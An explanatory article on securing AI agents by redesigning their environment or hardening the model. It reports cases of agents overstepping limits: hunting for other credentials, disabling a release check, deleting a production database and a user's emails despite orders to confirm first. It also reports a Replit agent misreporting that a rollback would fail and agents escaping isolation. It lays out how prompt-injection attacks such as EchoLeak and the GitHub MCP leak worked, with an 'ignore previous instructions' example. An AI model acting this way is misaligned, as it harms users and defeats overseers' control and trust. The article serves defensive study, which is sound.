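# Redesigning the environment or hardening the agent: two strategies for deploying AI agents safely

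## What are the two strategies, and where does each one act?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools or operating software, with some independence from its user. The model itself only produces text, but software around it turns some of that text into actions, such as sending an email, changing a database record or moving money. Most of the services that agents now act on are legacy systems, whose designers assumed that a person would operate them. Companies that want to use agents safely on these systems have two broad strategies. They can redesign the environment, meaning everything outside the agent that it acts on, with new protocols, permissions and interfaces. Or they can harden the agent, by training it, prompting it and screening what it reads, so that it behaves safely in the existing environment.

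The US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked developers, deployers and security researchers about the problem in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that these threats hold back adoption. Most commenters also thought that established security principles still apply but need adapting.

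### How an agent acts

Unlike a chatbot, an agent works in a loop. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes an agent as repeatedly planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting until it finishes the task or needs a person's input.

A company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. Invoices arrive as email attachments. The agent can search the mailbox, read the attachments, look up suppliers in the accounting software and send payments from the company's bank account. On Friday an employee types "pay this week's invoices". Nine of the ten invoices are genuine. The tenth is a forgery in the name of a regular supplier, with the forger's account number. The forger has also added a note in white text on a white background, which is invisible to a person but included in the text the agent extracts. The note says that the finance director has approved the new account, and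 it gives instructions to pay at once without asking for confirmation.

To do anything about these invoices the agent has to make tool calls. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, a tool call runs as follows:

1. The deployer's application sends the model the user's request, together with a list of available tools and the form of input that each one takes.
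2. The model's output contains a structured request, made up of a tool's name and its arguments.
3. The application extracts the arguments and runs the operation.
4. The application sends the model the whole conversation again, with the request and its result added.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model's output contains no further request.

A sample request in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* contains the tool name `get_weather`, the location "San Francisco, CA" and the unit "celsius". A request to pay one of the invoices might contain the tool name `pay_invoice`, a supplier, an account number and an amount.

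The model never runs anything itself. Between steps 2 and 3 the payment is only a line of data, which other software can inspect and refuse. (Some tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers, and there the deployer usually sees the request only after the operation has run.) The forger can influence the model at step 4, because opening an attachment adds its text, including whatever the forger wrote, to the conversation from which the model produces its next request.

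Where a service offers no structured interface, the agent has to operate the screen. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* and Google's *Computer use* document the same loop. The application supplies a screenshot, the model outputs an action, such as a left click at certain pixel coordinates or a string to type, and the application carries it out and sends back a new screenshot. Each click is technically a tool call too, but it contains much less information than a `pay_invoice` request, which includes a payee and an amount. A left click at (512, 742) specifies only a point on the screenshot, so a program checking the click must first work out which button was there.

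Agents on the web can also work from a page's code, or from the programming interface that a site offers to developers. In *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web*, Lù, Kamath and colleagues (2025) find drawbacks in both of these and in screenshots. A screenshot leaves out the contents of a closed menu. The code of a page can exceed a million tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes). Programming interfaces cover far fewer actions than the page itself, so the agent often has to go back to using the screen.

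### Prompt injection

The white text on the forged invoice is a prompt injection, which is text placed in material an agent reads that gets the agent to do something its user did not ask for. David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. An applicant hides a line in his CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. He can do this without access to the system because it will later process what he wrote.

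Engineers have solved this confusion of data with commands before by separating the two. Telephone switches once received control tones on the same line as the voice, so a caller could control the switch by whistling the right tones. A signalling standard of the 1980s ended this by moving the commands to a separate channel, as Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes. In SQL injection, the database version of the problem, an attacker types database commands into an ordinary field of a web form. Parameterised queries solve this by keeping the command separate from the user's data, so the database engine can never interpret the data as a command.

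Language models have no counterpart to the parameterised query. The deployer's instructions, the employee's request and the text of the invoice all arrive in one sequence of tokens, and the model simply predicts the next token. No grammar marks which tokens are commands and which are material to read. For this reason, David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully remove prompt injection the way parameterised queries removed SQL injection.

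Developers label the parts of the sequence to mark which text comes from the user and which from a tool. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates such labels as useful engineering practice but not as a hard security boundary. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) helps explain why. The researchers trained classifiers to read from a model's internal activity which speaker the model takes a piece of text to come from, and found that the model went by the text's style and not its label. When they labelled an entire conversation as user text, passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning still registered as its reasoning with an average probability of 85%, and as user text with only 2%.

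Even with perfect labels, a difficulty would remain, because an agent often should follow instructions that it finds in the middle of a task. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and other institutions, treats this as a separate research problem. An invoice, for example, is a request from an outsider to pay a specified sum into a specified account by a set date, and an agent that ignored every request in an attachment could not pay anybody. The agent has to judge correctly how much authority each request carries.

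It is unclear whether the weakness is permanent. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) compares two versions each of two small models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters. One version was trained to receive everything in the usual single sequence, the other in separate streams. The multi-stream versions resisted injection better without any special security training, although both kinds still did badly on Gandalf, a test in which an attacker can try repeatedly to extract a single secret. So the single stream looks like a feature of present designs, not of language models as such. Two small models are weak evidence, though, and for now David C advises builders to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that outsiders can always trick into misusing its powers, and to limit what a successful trick can achieve.

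### Changing the agent or changing its surroundings

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two strategies: interventions on the AI system itself, such as fine-tuning, prompting and filtering the training data, and "agent infrastructure". The paper defines agent infrastructure as technical systems and shared protocols external to agents that shape how agents interact with and affect the world. It compares the two strategies to approaches to road safety. Driver training changes the driver, while traffic lights, roundabouts, emergency lanes and speed cameras change the road and affect everyone who drives on it, including badly trained drivers.

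That reach is a large part of the case for changing the environment. A bank cannot retrain its customers' agents, which come from many developers and vary in quality, but it can decide what any of them may do with an account. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* takes the argument furthest, holding that builders should treat the model as untrusted, just as an operating system treats any program it runs. In the paper's view, a well-behaved model reduces the demands on the other defences, but security must not depend on it alone.

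The argument for hardening is that rules set in the environment can't settle every case in advance. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs beforehand. An agent's task arrives in ordinary language and may change halfway through, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* itself lists translating such requests into exact permissions as an unsolved problem. For example, "pay this week's invoices" doesn't specify whether to pay an invoice that arrived on Friday but bears last month's date, or one with an unexplained surcharge. Somebody or something has to decide, and when an agent works unattended, it is mostly the model. Chan and colleagues regard the two strategies as often complementary. For instance, a certification scheme could warn services away from agents that lack certain safeguards, which would reward hardening.

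The term "system-level" has nearly opposite meanings in different papers. Chan and colleagues use it for changes to the AI system itself. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, use it for controls that builders add outside the model. They call changes to the model "LLM-level" (for large language model) and hold that these give some protection but no guarantees.

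### Three places to intervene

Between them, the two strategies act in three places: inside the model, in a wrapper the deployer installs around it, and in the services and protocols that other parties run.

Training and prompting work on the model. Screening in effect does too, because filtering incoming text changes what the model reads. All three are forms of hardening, and their effect is probabilistic. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that such defences shape what an agent tends to do but do not limit what it is able to do. In the invoice case, a hardened agent would recognise the white text as an injection and ask the employee before paying.

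A wrapper is software that the deployer puts around an agent to limit or check its actions, without needing the cooperation of the services the agent uses. It may confine the agent to certain files and network addresses, hold some requests until a person approves them, or have a second model judge each action. The strictest kind contains a reference monitor, a small component that checks every action against a policy and that the agent cannot bypass or alter. A wrapper for the invoice agent could block any payment to an account not already on the supplier list. It would not need to detect the white text, and the payment would get no further than step 2 even if the forgery had fooled the model.

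A single product can use both hardening and wrapping. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two safeguards for the company's coding agent. The first scans what the agent reads and attaches a warning to suspicious text. This is hardening, because the agent can still act on the text. The second is a classifier that checks the riskier actions before they run and can block them, so it is a wrapper. The classifier is itself a language model and sometimes errs, so a wrapper does not by itself guarantee safety.

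Other changes are not up to the deployer. The bank could offer a login that can pay only listed suppliers, and suppliers could sign their invoices cryptographically. Shared standards can also help. One reason Anthropic gives for creating MCP (the Model Context Protocol, an open standard by which services offer tools and data to agents) is that an open protocol lets people design security into the infrastructure once, instead of patching it together for each deployment. Proposals for agent IDs and for services that can undo an agent's actions also depend on other parties.

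A wrapper belongs to the environment strategy because it constrains the model from outside without changing it. Unlike a new protocol or a new kind of bank login, it needs nobody else's consent, which makes it much easier to adopt. Chan and colleagues observe that an oversight layer, their term for monitoring combined with a means to step in, is useful immediately even if few others adopt one, while an agent ID is useful only once other parties recognise it. The company can wrap its invoice agent this week, but it has to wait for the bank to provide a supplier-only login.

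The drawback of this independence is that a wrapper can only work with what the services expose. If the bank offers a single login with full power over the account, the agent holds all of that power just by being logged in, which is called ambient authority. If the only way in is a website, the wrapper has to interpret clicks on an image of the page.

### Three sources of harm

Harm from an agent may come from an outside attacker, as in prompt injection, which gets much of the attention. It may also come from an honest mistake or from an agent that exceeds its instructions.

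The attacker's forged invoice contains two separate traps, the hidden note and the false account number. The false number would be dangerous even without the note, as it is to a human clerk. Defences against injected instructions don't necessarily catch false information like this. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a similar problem with an agent that collects a company's invoices. If a separate model without tools examines each file, a malicious file can no longer redirect the agent, but it can still be mistaken for an invoice.

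Honest mistakes come from misreading the situation. Anthropic, whose engineers keep an internal log of such incidents, mentions agents that mistake a shared resource for a test copy. In one case, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which may have belonged to someone else. The invoice agent would make this kind of mistake if it took a supplier's reminder for a new invoice and paid the same bill twice.

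An agent exceeds its instructions when it understands the goal but takes steps towards it that the user would not approve. One agent in Anthropic's log hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Another failed a check before a software release and reran the command with the check switched off. An invoice agent that split a payment in two to get under an approval limit would also be exceeding its instructions. Anthropic separately lists misaligned models, which pursue goals of their own, and reports that it does not currently see this in practice. Exceeding instructions can still be serious. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites an incident in which agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations, running with reduced safeguards, escaped their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging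 Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Training a model to disregard strangers' instructions does not teach it to recognise a duplicate bill or to stop at an approval limit. A limit in the environment, by contrast, applies whatever the reason for the action. The supplier-list rule stops a payment to the forger's account whether the model obeyed the hidden note or trusted the number on the page. It does not stop a bill from being paid twice, because the supplier is on the list and the agent is permitted to take every step involved.

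## Why do systems built for people fail when AI agents use them?

A legacy system typically checks which account a request comes from and whether that account has permission. Its designers relied on the person using it to judge much of the rest. They seldom wrote down what they expected of that person, but the checks they left out imply at least five assumptions.

### What legacy systems assume about their operator

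Designers assume that a request from a logged-in session is what the account's owner wants. Railway, which hosts software and databases for other businesses, built its programming interface on this assumption. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that when a customer authenticates and calls an operation, the operation runs. This worked for people, who know why they are typing a command, and for scripts, which only run commands that somebody wrote beforehand. An agent chooses its commands as it works, based on its own interpretation of the task, which can drift from what the user meant. The login then identifies the user but doesn't show that the user wants the action.

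Another assumption is that people work slowly. Somebody who deletes the wrong emails by hand will probably notice after the first few. An agent can delete hundreds before its user reaches the computer to stop it, as happened to a Meta researcher in February 2026.

Systems built for people also depend on their users noticing when something looks odd. Software engineers usually keep a "staging" copy of their system for tests, separate from the "production" system that customers use. Abdelwahab points out that a person knows the difference even when the programming interface treats both alike, but an agent often doesn't.

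Fear of blame also protects systems. A bookkeeper with access to the company's bank account could empty it, but she would lose her job and might go to prison. An agent has no job to lose, so any caution it shows has to come from its training or its instructions. Abdelwahab writes that a person who realises they have caused an accident stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to carry on and sometimes makes things worse, though this is one company's impression and not a measurement.

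Finally, people rarely use all their permissions. An employee may have access to thousands of shared files but open only a few dozen in a year, so granting too much access seems to do little harm. An agent that searches every file for every question uses all of that access, so the excess can cause harm.

All of these assumptions sometimes fail for people too. Employees click on phishing links, and a few steal. Companies could tolerate occasional failures, but with an agent, several assumptions can fail in the same few seconds.

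### Ambient authority

An agent usually gets permissions it doesn't need through ambient authority, by running under its user's account. On an ordinary desktop computer, a program can do nearly everything that the user who started it can do. A text editor opened to correct a letter could also delete the family photographs. The operating system would allow the deletion because the user's account is on the access list, which records who may read or change each file, and it doesn't check what the user opened the editor to do.

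People have put up with programs having broad permissions because an ordinary program's code keeps it well within them. A text editor, for example, contains no code for deleting photographs, even if it has permission to delete them. A language model with command-line access may produce any command, so its permissions become the only firm limit on what it does. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked better permission frameworks for agents third among priorities for AI security, behind a national deterrence strategy and better sharing of information about incidents.

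### The confused deputy

Ambient authority caused problems long before language models existed. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, published in 1988, tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, in a directory named SYSX. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features customers used and wrote them to a file in SYSX. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX.

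The company's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file named (SYSX)BILL. A customer learned this name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler requested permission from the operating system to write to the file. The operating system checked the compiler's licence, which covered everything in SYSX, and opened the file. The compiler then overwrote the billing records with its debugging output.

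Nobody had violated an access rule. The customer had no permission to write to the billing file, but only the compiler wrote to it, and the compiler had permission. A finer access list that let the compiler write only to the statistics file would have saved the billing records, but a customer could then have named the statistics file as the destination and destroyed that instead. The list records only who is making a request, and the compiler made both its own requests and those on the customer's behalf.

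Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources and no way to specify which one it was using. The customer's authority was for writing the debugging output, and Tymshare's was for writing the statistics. Extra checks inside the compiler didn't solve the problem, because customers had good reasons to send output to other directories, and a list of forbidden names would have needed an update whenever somebody added a sensitive file. Tymshare then added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's own solution was the capability, an unforgeable token that both names a file and grants the right to use it. With capabilities, a customer would have had to supply permission to use the file along with its name.

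An agent that reads email is in much the same position as the compiler. In the invoice example, the forger cannot log in to the company's bank, just as Tymshare's customer could not write to the billing file. But the agent that reads the forger's note can log in, and the bank receives a properly authenticated payment request. David C was alluding to Hardy's story when he called the language model a "confusable deputy".

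The agent's confusion goes further than the compiler's, though. Tymshare's customer controlled only a file name, entered where the compiler expected one, and the compiler otherwise ran as its programmers intended, whereas text in an email can influence every tool call the agent makes afterwards. Letting the agent choose which authority to use would not help much, because prompt injection corrupts its judgement of whose request it is carrying out.

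Hardy also remarks that the compiler's code for writing output was correct when written and became wrong only when Tymshare granted the licence. Similarly, a mailbox that accepts messages from strangers can become dangerous when its owner connects an agent to it, even though the mailbox itself hasn't changed.

### Two leaks demonstrated by researchers

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's data. It can search the user's mailbox, cloud storage, Office files, internal websites and Teams chat history, according to *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025). Only employees can use Copilot, but anyone can email them. Ravia's team at the security company Aim found that a single email was enough to extract confidential data.

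The email sat in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question that seemed related to it. Copilot then retrieved the email along with internal material. Following the email's instructions, it put the most sensitive information it had into a web address in its answer. The employee's browser contacted that address to load an image, which sent the information to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft had a classifier to catch prompt injections and restrictions on links and images, but the researchers got past all of them. The classifier missed the email because the instructions in it appeared to address the human recipient and never mentioned AI.

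Ravia compares Copilot to a "suid binary", a Unix program that runs with its owner's privileges no matter who starts it. Hardy's compiler, which had a special licence, worked similarly.

EchoLeak was a demonstration, and Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. The researchers had a working attack in January 2025 and reported it privately, Microsoft repaired its servers in May, and the public learned of the flaw in June (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*).

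A better model might have ignored the email, but Ravia considers such messages inherently hard to detect because people do email each other instructions. Removing Copilot's access to company files would have worked but made it useless. Reddy and Gujral recommend the more practical restriction of never mixing external emails with internal documents in the model's context. They accept that Copilot would then miss some relevant information.

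Accounts differ on whether customers could have imposed this restriction themselves. Ravia knew of no setting that would have prevented the attack, but Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, a later Q&A page, mentions that organisations can configure Copilot to ignore external email. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's patches added such options, which may explain the difference. The repair did not end the problem completely, as Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* records another Copilot flaw, since fixed, that let an unauthorised attacker obtain information.

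The second demonstration involved GitHub, where programmers keep their projects in public or private repositories. On a public repository, anyone can open an "issue", a public report of a problem. GitHub also has an MCP server that lets agents work with repositories. Agents can access private repositories too, because the server uses the user's account, as Heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains.

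*GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test by the security company Invariant Labs, which used a demonstration account with a public Pac-Man game and several private repositories. The researchers opened an issue on the game complaining that its author deserved wider recognition and requesting a chapter about the author based on all of the author's repositories. They then asked an agent running Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent read the private repositories and published what it found in a proposed change to the game's public repository, including the name of a private project, the user's plan to move to South America and the user's salary. The agent's application asks for approval of each tool call by default, but many users switch to "Always Allow" and stop checking.

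This attack works even if every tool is trustworthy, unlike attacks that hide instructions in a tool's description. Simon Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, attributes it to a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. Copilot also had all three.

A login restricted to the Pac-Man repository would have prevented the leak whatever the model did. Invariant Labs suggests a similar rule, enforced by a wrapper, that confines the agent to one repository per session. The company sells software that enforces such rules. The one-repository rule also blocks legitimate tasks that need two repositories.

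Invariant Labs doubts that a better model would be enough. Claude 4 Opus was new and had extensive safety training, yet a fairly simple injection worked on it, and no general training can teach a model what each organisation considers confidential. A later model might well refuse this particular request, but the user would have to rely on it to refuse every variation. In August, GitHub (2025) announced a partial fix, saying it would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. This would probably not have stopped the salary from leaking.

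### Two losses without an attacker

Several developers have lost production databases to coding agents, with no attacker involved. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev describes how an agent ran a command that wiped the system behind his course platform. The loss at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms, is better documented because both the company and its host, Railway, published accounts. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 24 April 2026.

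In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane reports that an agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging when it found that some credentials did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume, which required an access token, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the company's Railway account. In nine seconds the agent deleted the volume, which contained the production database and the backups stored with it.

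The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Railway recovered the missing data after two days, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

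When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That explanation is weak evidence of the real cause, since a model can produce a plausible account of its actions that doesn't reflect what led to them. In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted a production database and told its user that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself (Fortune, 2025). Replit then began automatically separating development databases from production ones.

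A narrower permission might have saved PocketOS's database. Crane says every Railway token has full power. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious. He says these tokens restrict a customer's program to, for example, one project or one environment. A token restricted to staging would have prevented the deletion, but one for managing production domains might not have, unless Railway could also restrict it to particular operations, which is one of Crane's demands.

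A better model would probably have asked first, though Crane objects that he was already using the most capable model on sale, with explicit rules against destructive actions. The easiest remedy was a delay. Railway's website already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours in case a person clicked the wrong button, but its programming interface deleted them immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to the programming interface and now delays the deletion of backups too.

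OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers as a personal assistant. It can run commands, read and write files, and send messages. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) warns that it inherits the trust of the machine and of every identity it can use. By default, it runs commands on the user's computer without asking for approval. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* defends this as "intentional UX" (user experience). OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describes an optional way to confine the agent's tools.

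In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, connected OpenClaw to her main inbox. She asked it to suggest emails to delete or archive and told it to confirm before acting, but it started deleting emails without checking with her. In her post, reproduced in ForkLog's *OpenClaw AI Agent Runs Amok, Deletes Meta Researcher's Emails*, she says she couldn't stop it from her phone and ran to her Mac mini. The agent deleted over 200 emails, according to Çıtak (2026).

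Yue had tested the agent on a small inbox, where it worked well. In Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* (2026), she explains that her real inbox contained more text than the model could process at once, so OpenClaw compressed the earlier part of the session into a summary. The summary probably left out her instruction to wait. She wasn't certain this was the whole cause. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she says she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find, but may have missed something.

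If Yue is right, a better model would have helped only by keeping her instruction in the summary, and software that stored the instruction separately would have kept it more reliably. A login that let the agent read and label emails but not delete them would have prevented the loss. Microsoft advises people to run OpenClaw only on a separate machine, but that would not have protected an online mailbox the agent could still log in to. It also recommends dedicated accounts and non-sensitive data. Following that advice would have protected Yue's emails, but the agent could not then have tidied her inbox, which was why she used it.

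Yue's immediate fix was to stop the program by hand. According to OpenClaw's documentation from September 2026, commands still run without approval by default. The default restrictions in OpenClaw's *Security* mostly limit who can contact the agent. For example, unknown senders usually receive a pairing code instead of reaching the agent.

Access to a whole machine also attracts criminals. Users extend OpenClaw with "skills", add-ons that they can download from a public registry. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, cites scans by Koi Security that found 341 malicious skills on 1 February 2026 and 824 by 16 February. One piece of malware spread this way steals data from Apple computers. A better model might decline to install such a skill, but once the code is running, only the account's and machine's permissions limit what it can take.

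## How far can training and screening harden an agent?

A company that can't narrow its agent's permissions depends on how the model behaves. Developers can train the model to judge better which text to obey, and run a second program that looks for prompt injections before the model acts on them. Both methods have improved quickly since 2025, but unevenly. On one 2026 benchmark, attacks succeeded ten times as often against OpenAI's best model of the time as against Anthropic's.

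### Training and screening

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described the basic idea behind this training in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). The developer's instructions rank highest, the user's come next, and text that arrives through a tool, such as a web page or an email, ranks lowest. The model trains on many conversations in which lower-ranked text contains instructions. It learns to follow those that fit what the higher-ranked parties want and to ignore those that conflict. If an employee asked it to pay invoices, a model that had learned this perfectly would take the amount and due date from an invoice but ignore a note telling it to skip confirmation.

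The ranking helps only if the model correctly identifies where each piece of text came from. Ye and colleagues found that models identify the source by style more than by label, so an attacker's text may get too high a rank if it imitates a developer's instructions.

Developers teach a model to resist attacks mainly through adversarial training, which means attacking it during training and rewarding it when it doesn't comply. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* describes how the company does this with reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. The model works through simulated web content containing injections and earns a reward when it identifies an injection and refuses to comply, even if the text sounds official or urgent. Developers also have to reward the model for finishing the user's task, or it could learn to ignore every document.

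Screening adds a classifier, here a program that labels text or images "suspicious" or "not suspicious". Anthropic scans all untrusted content that enters the model's context for commands in hidden text, altered images and deceptive buttons. When the classifier flags something, the software adjusts the model's behaviour. A developer can update a classifier without retraining the agent, but the classifier has to recognise the attack. The EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifier by appearing to address a human reader.

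Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety and performance report released with the model in July, shows how much screening adds. An automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Against the older Opus 4.8 without a screening classifier, 7.03% of attempts succeeded, with at least one success in 23 scenarios. With the classifier, 2.09% succeeded, with at least one success in 15 scenarios. Screening therefore cut successful attempts by about 70%, but given 200 attempts, the attacker still succeeded in more than a third of the scenarios.

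### OpenAI's retraining loop for Atlas

Atlas is OpenAI's web browser. In its agent mode, a model views pages, clicks and types in the user's browser, often while the user is logged in to email and other accounts. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains how the company searches for prompt injections that work on this agent and then trains the agent to resist them.

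The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning. It drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which works out how the browser agent would respond to it. The simulator returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the draft, and repeats the cycle several times before committing to a final version. OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over outside attackers, who can't see the agent's full reasoning.

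When the attacker finds a new class of attack that works, OpenAI trains the agent against it, giving priority to attacks that currently succeed. By December 2025, the company had released one retrained version to all Atlas users. It also uses records of the attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards outside the model.

In one attack the loop found, the user asked only for an out-of-office reply, but an email planted in the user's inbox got the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. According to OpenAI, most earlier automated attackers found simple failures, such as a single unwanted tool call, while this attacker could steer an agent through tens or hundreds of steps.

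OpenAI's account of Atlas included no attack success rates, so it is hard to tell how much the retraining achieved. *GPT‑Red* (OpenAI, 2026) gives more figures for a successor. GPT-Red is an attacking model trained alongside a group of defending models. It earns a reward for each successful injection, and the defenders earn one for resisting and completing their original tasks. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find stronger and more varied attacks. OpenAI used the finished attacker to generate injections for training GPT-5.6, its summer 2026 model family.

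GPT-Red is much better than people at attacking agents, at least in the setting OpenAI tested. On an internal copy of a public attack competition, it broke the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, against 13% for human attackers. It also got a live agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut prices and cancel another customer's order. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it wrote that human experts consistently outperform automated systems at finding creative attacks, but that may no longer be true.

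GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. OpenAI also found that Sol had not become less capable or more likely to refuse legitimate requests.

A model can become very good at resisting the attacker it trained with and still be vulnerable to others. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded more often against GPT-5.6 when they arrived through tools and outside content, which is how they would reach an invoice agent. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), GPT-Red is weak at attacks that unfold over several exchanges and has limited ability with attacks hidden in images, so training against it probably gives less protection against both kinds.

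This training takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI used as much for GPT-Red as for some of its largest training runs of this kind. A company that merely uses an agent can't do anything similar and has to wait for its supplier's next model.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

For several years, researchers tested defences mostly on fixed collections of known attacks. A defence could do very well on such a test because its designers had prepared for those attacks. A real attacker can study the defence first and then look for a way around it.

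In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences. These covered much of what developers were then trying, including special prompts, additional training and filters. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using both automated search and human attackers, and beat most of the twelve over 90% of the time. The original tests of many of these defences had found attack success rates near zero.

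The study discredited the earlier test results more than it did hardening itself. It predates the large-scale adversarial training of 2026, in which the developer's own attacker also adapts. But it set a standard that developers now largely accept. Anthropic cites the study in its system card when warning that fixed collections of attacks can give a false sense of security.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

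Gray Swan ran a public competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, in which people attacked current models for $40,000 in prizes. The organisers' paper, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and other AI companies helped design the competition, as did the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

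Each of the 41 scenarios gave the agent an ordinary task, such as checking a mailbox for urgent messages. The participant controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, and had to use it to make the agent take a specified harmful action, such as marking an email about a contract deadline as read. In nearly all scenarios, the agent's final answer also had to give the user no hint of the attack. A program checked whether the agent had taken the action, and a language model judged the answer. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, because the organisers gave the models random names.

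Participants broke all 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded, or about 3%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable. Participants broke it in every scenario, and 8.5% of attempts against it succeeded. The rate for Moonshot's Kimi K2 was 4.8%. Anthropic's three models did best, with rates of 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Participants still found a working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

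More capable models were not reliably safer. Across all the models, scores on a test of scientific reasoning correlated only weakly with attack success, and the correlation was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar reasoning scores but very different attack success rates. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a developer's training methods matter more than a model's general capability.

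They also reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks in this set that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models, while attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker who finds a way past the most resistant model can therefore probably use it widely without knowing which model a company's agent runs on.

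These rates are difficult to translate into real risk. Participants could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for, information that real attackers seldom have, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound for attacks that get one turn. But the bound applies only to attackers like those who took part, and GPT-Red's results suggest that stronger ones now exist. The organisers also turned off most models' reasoning before answering. Reasoning appeared to help the one model they tested with and without it.

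### What repeated attempts add

An attacker can usually try more than once. The forger in the invoice example can send a new invoice every week, or ten on the same day. How much this helps him depends on whether each attempt has an independent chance of success.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that 4.7% of single attempts succeeded against Opus 4.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks. If every attempt had the same, independent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.953ⁿ, which is about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6% for ten attempts and 63.0% for a hundred.

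The prediction is nearly right for ten attempts but far too high for a hundred, probably because some scenarios are easier to attack than others. Attacks succeed early in the easy scenarios, so most later attempts target scenarios where many attacks have already failed.

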